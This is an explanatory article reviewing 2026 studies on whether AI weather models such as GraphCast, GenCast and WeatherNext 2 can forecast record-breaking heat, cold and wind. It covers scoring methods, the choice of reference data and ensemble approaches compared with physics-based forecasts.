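Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested how the deterministic models handle new records. For each land grid cell and calendar month, they used the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as the existing records. In 2020, ERA5 values broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. Each count is one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave contributes many.

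Over all cases, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast is made), and all three AI models did better on wind. For record-breaking events, however, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the largest gap at lead times of a few days or less. The AI models forecast too few records. Their forecasts for heat records were too cool, and this underestimate grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken.

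Zhang and colleagues read this as an implicit cap near the most extreme value in the training data. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says models based on physical laws don't have this "implicit ceiling". The team also expects probabilistic AI models to face similar difficulties, since those models train on the same history.

### Why a perfect average falls short on records

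Two studies from October 2026 dispute this reading. A network that minimises squared error learns the average of the possible futures, and an average seldom reaches the extremes. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the possible temperatures follow a bell curve with mean 41 °C and standard deviation 1 °C. The local record is 40 °C, and the outcome is 43 °C. A deterministic model that had learned the average perfectly would forecast 41 °C, which is 2 °C too low.

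Over all possible outcomes, the average error of the 41 °C forecast is zero. Keeping only the outcomes above some threshold discards the low ones, so the average of those that remain must exceed 41 °C. Raising the threshold then removes the lowest of the remaining outcomes, and the gap can only grow or stay the same:

| Outcomes kept | Share of all outcomes | Average outcome | Average error of the forecast |
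| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 41.0 °C | 0 |
| Above 40 °C | 84% | 41.3 °C | −0.3 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 16% | 42.5 °C | −1.5 °C |
| Above 43 °C | 2% | 43.4 °C | −2.4 °C |

The shortfall grows with the margin, as in Zhang and colleagues' results, but this forecast has no upper limit. It also predicts too few records, for a similar reason. If the mean is 39 °C and the standard deviation is again 1 °C, the temperature breaks the record 16% of the time. Over a hundred such days, a forecast of the exact mean would predict no records, but about 16 would occur.

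Selecting cases by their outcomes also favours models whose forecasts are too hot. Forecasting 42 °C instead of 41 °C reduces the average shortfall on outcomes above 42 °C from 1.5 to 0.5 °C, but doubles the mean squared error over all outcomes from 1 to 2. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues knew of it and also checked cases selected by forecast, in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate.

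But selection alone can't explain HRES's lead. Suppose HRES were one random draw from the same bell curve. On outcomes above any threshold, its average error would equal that of the 41 °C forecast, because the draw contains no extra information about the outcome. Its mean squared error would be larger by 1, the variance of the draw. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, attribute HRES's smaller errors on records to the fact that a single physical run doesn't shrink towards the mean. By this arithmetic, that isn't enough to make the errors smaller. HRES must also have had better information, a warm bias, or an advantage in the data used to evaluate it.

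### The reference can decide the winner

No data set gives the exact temperature of every grid cell. Besides ERA5, researchers use the operational analysis, the starting state of each HRES forecast. The analysis has a finer grid than ERA5 and comes from a newer version of the Centre's model. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice by scoring most AI models against ERA5 but HRES against its own analysis.

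Van Velthoven and colleagues scored all four models against the same reference, on a coarser grid. The table gives the root-mean-square error two days ahead for the same 2020 ERA5 records. Only the data used to measure the error change.

| | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against operational analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against operational analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
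| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For both heat and cold records, each side did better than the other against the data closest to its own, so the ranking reversed with the choice of reference. The same reversal appears in the errors over all cases, so it isn't specific to extremes. For wind, HRES was better against both references, including when the records were defined using the operational analysis.

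Zhang and colleagues also scored the operational GraphCast against the operational analysis, the data used in the final stage of its training. HRES still had smaller errors on records, even though GraphCast's training included 2020, the test year. Mismatched references can't explain this result, so HRES may have a real advantage in deterministic forecasts of record temperatures, at least at short lead times. But that wouldn't establish a limit on what AI models can forecast.

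### From one forecast to many: GenCast

If the average is the wrong thing to forecast, a model can sample possible futures instead. GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), does this. To forecast 12 hours ahead, it starts from pure noise and refines it in several passes, using the current and previous weather states as inputs. It adds the result to the current state to get the next one, then repeats the process with new noise. Thirty of these steps make a 15-day forecast. The noise plays the same role as the latent variable z.

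Price and colleagues trained GenCast on ERA5 from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2019 with 50 sampled forecasts. It had a better CRPS than the European ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. (Nature Asia gives 97.2% for the version published in *Nature*.)

The GenCast study also included an ensemble made by running GraphCast from varied starting states, which is the easiest way to get a spread from a deterministic network. The spread was consistently too narrow because GraphCast predicts averages, and these differ less than the possible futures do. The GraphCast ensemble beat the European ensemble on only 27% of the combinations, while GenCast beat it on 99.6%.

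The comparison also suggests why wind is difficult for deterministic models. GraphCast predicts the eastward and northward parts of the wind separately. If a 10 m/s wind is equally likely to blow from the east or the west, each part averages to zero, so the speed calculated from those averages is zero, although the true speed is 10 m/s either way. GraphCast's wind speeds were much too low on average, whereas GenCast computes the speed within each sample and had almost no such bias. GraphCast's bias probably accounts for some of the missing wind records.

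### FGN, step by step

FGN replaces the repeated refinement with a single pass. Alet and colleagues trained it on the CRPS at each location, and Google runs it as WeatherNext 2.

1. The network takes in the two latest global weather states, six hours apart.
2. The sampler draws 32 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. A matrix multiplication turns them into another vector of 32 numbers.
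3. This vector goes to every conditional normalisation layer in the network. Such a layer rescales the network's internal values, and the vector determines how. The layer uses the same learned parameters at every location, so one draw changes the forecast for the whole globe together.
4. The network outputs the weather six hours later, about 87 million numbers.
5. That output becomes the newest input, the sampler draws a new noise vector, and after 60 steps the forecast reaches 15 days.

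The noise represents aleatoric uncertainty, which here includes processes too small for the grid. To represent epistemic uncertainty, Alet and colleagues train four networks from different random starts. Each forecast uses one network throughout, and 14 forecasts from each network give an ensemble of 56. In the variance formula, the noise accounts for the variance within each network, and the differences between the four networks' means account for the rest.

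In training, each network makes two forecasts per example with different noise, and the fair CRPS scores them at every location. With two samples, the score is zero if the outcome lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer sample. For an outcome of 12, samples of 11 and 14 score 0, and samples of 13 and 14 score 1. Spreading the samples very widely doesn't improve the score, because two independent draws often land on the same side of the outcome, and the nearer one is then far away.

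Alet and colleagues compared FGN with GenCast over 2023, using ensembles of 56 forecasts from each model and the operational analysis as the reference. FGN had the better CRPS on 99.9% of the combinations of variable and lead time, by 6.5% on average and up to 18%. Its spread matched its errors closely at all lead times. The two models were about equally useful for deciding whether to prepare for extreme heat (above the 99.99th percentile), but FGN was more useful for extreme wind. FGN was eight times faster, although its networks are about three times as large.

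An ablation, in which the researchers remove parts of the system, shows where some of the gain comes from:

| Version of FGN | Combinations better than GenCast | Average gain in CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One network of GenCast's size, 12-hour steps, trained on single steps | 91% | 2.7% |
| The same, also trained on chains of up to eight steps | 99.8% | 4.0% |
| Four larger networks, 6-hour steps, also trained on chains | 99.9% | 6.5% |

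One network with 32 random numbers already beats GenCast. The last step up changes the size of the networks, their number and the length of the time step all at once, so the ensemble's contribution remains unknown. A test on cyclone tracks has the same problem, because it also combines larger networks with the ensemble. It is therefore unclear from these results whether the four networks widen the spread on unfamiliar weather. Comparing the full system with four times as many samples from one of its networks would answer this without further training.

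### Scoring the tail without selecting on outcomes

To judge forecasts of extremes fairly, a score has to include the days when nothing extreme happened. The tail-weighted CRPS does this by counting only the part of the ordinary CRPS above a threshold t that the researcher sets in advance:

tail-weighted CRPS = ∫ from t to ∞ of (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

An equivalent method is to replace every forecast sample and outcome below t with t, then compute the ordinary CRPS. For cold records, the integral covers values below the threshold.

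For the forecast with mean 41 °C and standard deviation 1 °C, a threshold at the 40 °C record and an outcome of 43 °C, the score is 1.45. If the outcome were 38 °C, or any other value below the record, the score would be 0.60, a penalty for the probability that the forecast gave to a record that didn't happen. A single-value forecast of 41 °C scores 2 and 1 in the same two cases. Warming the whole bell curve by 1 °C improves the score for 43 °C from 1.45 to 0.60 but worsens the score for 38 °C from 0.60 to 1.45, so forecasting too warm is no longer an advantage.

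Raising the threshold t lowers the score however good the forecast is. With t at 42 °C, the score for 43 °C falls to 0.86. Researchers therefore compare two models at the same threshold and don't treat a drop caused by raising it as an improvement.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, used this score to reassess the deterministic models. They converted each model's forecasts into distributions with the same statistical procedure. For each variable, location and lead time, the procedure finds the distributions with the lowest average CRPS while ensuring that a higher forecast never gives a lower distribution. They then scored these distributions on about 20 million pairs of forecast and outcome per variable and lead time.

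GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at thresholds at the level of historical records. Deterministic models mute the peaks, but their forecasts evidently still contain information about how likely an extreme is. However, the recalibration procedure fits its distributions to the test data, so these scores are the best that recalibration could achieve. A forecaster who had to fit it on earlier years would do worse.

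### Four AI ensembles on the land records of 2022

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested whether AI ensembles forecast record-breaking weather well without any such correction. They took monthly records for 1979 to 2021 from ERA5 and scored 2022 forecasts for land outside Antarctica, on a coarse 1.5-degree grid, at lead times of 2, 5, 7 and 10 days. They then moved the threshold beyond the record in steps, measured in standard deviations of each location's yearly extremes for that month.

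| System | Source of the spread | Last year of training data | Forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArchesWeatherGen | Noise that a flow model turns into a correction to a deterministic forecast | 2019 | 64 |
| U-Cast | Monte Carlo dropout and separately trained networks | 2019 | 64 |
| WeatherNext 2 (FGN) | Noise vector and separately trained networks | 2021 | 64 |
| GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast | Noise refined by diffusion | 2018 | 32 |

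Only some of these systems sample a latent variable, and U-Cast gets its spread entirely from dropout and an ensemble. The test compares whole systems with the European ensemble, so it can't show that an advantage comes from one source of randomness, especially as the training periods and starting data also differ.

For temperature, all four beat the European ensemble at the record threshold at every lead time. The ranges below show the worst and best of the four systems, scored against ERA5:

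| Reduction in tail-weighted CRPS | Threshold at the record | Two standard deviations beyond it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat, 2 days ahead | 18% to 34% | 55% to 62% |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | 2% to 10% | 26% to 46% |
| Cold, 2 days ahead | 34% to 41% | 20% to 42% |

For heat, the AI models' advantage over the European ensemble grew beyond the historical record, whereas it should have vanished if the models could not forecast past that record. This is good evidence against a general limit of that kind, but weaker evidence that AI ensembles forecast extreme heat well when it occurs. Much of the growing gap reflects the European ensemble's false alarms. Two standard deviations beyond the record, it gave heat about eight times as much total probability as the observed frequency justified. Only 28 combinations of grid cell and time were actually that hot, and several may belong to the same heatwave.

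At the record threshold two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in score for heat came from cases in which no record was set. On the heat records that did occur, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the European ensemble's, and on the deepest ones 18% worse. These two comparisons include only cases in which a record was set, so they favour a model that over-forecasts, as the European ensemble did. Still, assigning low probability to records that don't happen is a different skill from anticipating those that do. For deep cold records, the improvement came from cases in which a record was set. WeatherNext 2's average score on those records was 0.38 °C, about half of the European ensemble's 0.74 °C.

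The results for wind were weaker. Two days ahead, three of the systems improved on the European ensemble's tail score at the record threshold by 16% to 19%, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were both about 5% worse than the ensemble, and WeatherNext 2 forecast such winds about five times too often. Only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead of the ensemble at every lead time and threshold. Yet its ordinary CRPS for wind two days ahead was 19.5% worse than the ensemble's, so a good tail score does not guarantee good forecasts of everyday weather.

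The choice of reference data affected these results too. Against the operational analysis, the three systems that rely on ERA5 had an ordinary CRPS for two-day temperature forecasts 43% to 61% worse than the European ensemble's. WeatherNext 2, which finished its training on that analysis and starts its forecasts from it, was 31% better than the ensemble. At the heat-record threshold, the three ERA5-reliant systems generally lost the advantage they had shown against ERA5, but most regained an advantage further beyond the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore suggest that some of the growing advantage against ERA5 reflects a mismatch between the European ensemble and the ERA5 records.

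### Heat records on a finer grid

Wessel and colleagues used a grid with 0.25 degrees between points and lead times of 12 hours to 5 days, also for land in 2022. They compared WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast with the European ensemble, and with a statistically corrected version of that ensemble. The correction fits a bell curve to past errors, with variance

σ² = γ + δs²

where s² is the ensemble's variance. This is the combination of a constant and a factor that would also have suited S-JEPA's spread.

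They scored the forecasts against the operational analysis and took the records for 1979 to 2017 from ERA5, with a separate record for each location, month and hour of the day. The Brier score in the table is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it wasn't. The first two columns are for forecasts three days ahead. The last column gives the range over all lead times.

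| | Gain in ordinary CRPS over the European ensemble | Gain in Brier score for records | Records hotter than every forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |
| Operational GenCast | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| Corrected European ensemble | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| European ensemble | – | – | 39–45% |

The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the AI models, but partly because its forecasts were too wide. Records were broken only 0.72 times as often as it predicted, compared with 0.97 for WeatherNext 2 and 1.48 for the raw ensemble. Widening a forecast reduces the share of missed records, just as it increases coverage, so that share isn't enough on its own to judge a forecast.

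In this study, the European ensemble underestimated the probability of records, whereas in Van Velthoven and colleagues' study it overestimated the probability of extreme heat. The results are compatible because one study used the operational analysis and a threshold at the record, while the other used ERA5 and a threshold far beyond the record.

During the heatwave of 19 July 2022, the observed temperature in London was above every member of the European ensemble forecast, both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI models, GenCast in particular, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value. In Brussels, the AI models' early forecasts were too hot but became more accurate as the day approached, while the European ensemble was too cool throughout.

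The operational AI models lost much of this advantage when scored against ERA5. The European ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead, when it is night over most land, but the AI models did better half a day later. ERA5 contained 622,799 record cases in 2022 and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern in a test on 2020, clearly beating the European ensemble when scored against ERA5 but ranking as the worst model against the operational analysis.

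Wessel and colleagues also tested the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations, a more neutral reference. Neither AI model was trained directly on these readings, although both reference data sets incorporate them. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10% at 3 days ahead and 19% at 3.5 days, and GenCast improved it by 7% and 16%. These gains support the main result but are smaller. About half of the station records were still hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for the European ensemble. Part of this must be because a thermometer measures one place and a forecast gives the average over a grid cell, but a user who needs the temperature at one place shouldn't rely on the raw spread of the forecasts.

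### How unfamiliar is a new record?

A record in these studies is a value that has not occurred before at that location in that month. Zhang and colleagues count it as out-of-distribution because at least one variable lies outside its past range there. But the networks share their weights across the globe, so a value new to London may resemble summer days in Spain that appear thousands of times in the training data. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because the weather pattern resembled past extremes in other regions. Conversely, an atmospheric pattern can be entirely new without breaking any record. Local records are therefore a mild form of unfamiliarity, and testing on them can't establish how a model would behave in weather unlike anything in its training data.

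Some of these records are milder still because of the training periods. Wessel and colleagues' records end in 2017, but the operational models they tested were also trained on later years, up to 2021. A 2022 temperature that beat the record as of 2017 may have been lower than one already in the network's training data for the same place. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this by extending the records to 2021.

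A harder test would remove the most extreme events from the training data everywhere, retrain the network and check whether its ensemble still gives such events a reasonable probability. Wessel and colleagues point to early experiments that retrain models in this way. Running the test on FGN with one network and then with four would also measure how much the separately trained networks add beyond the range of the training data.
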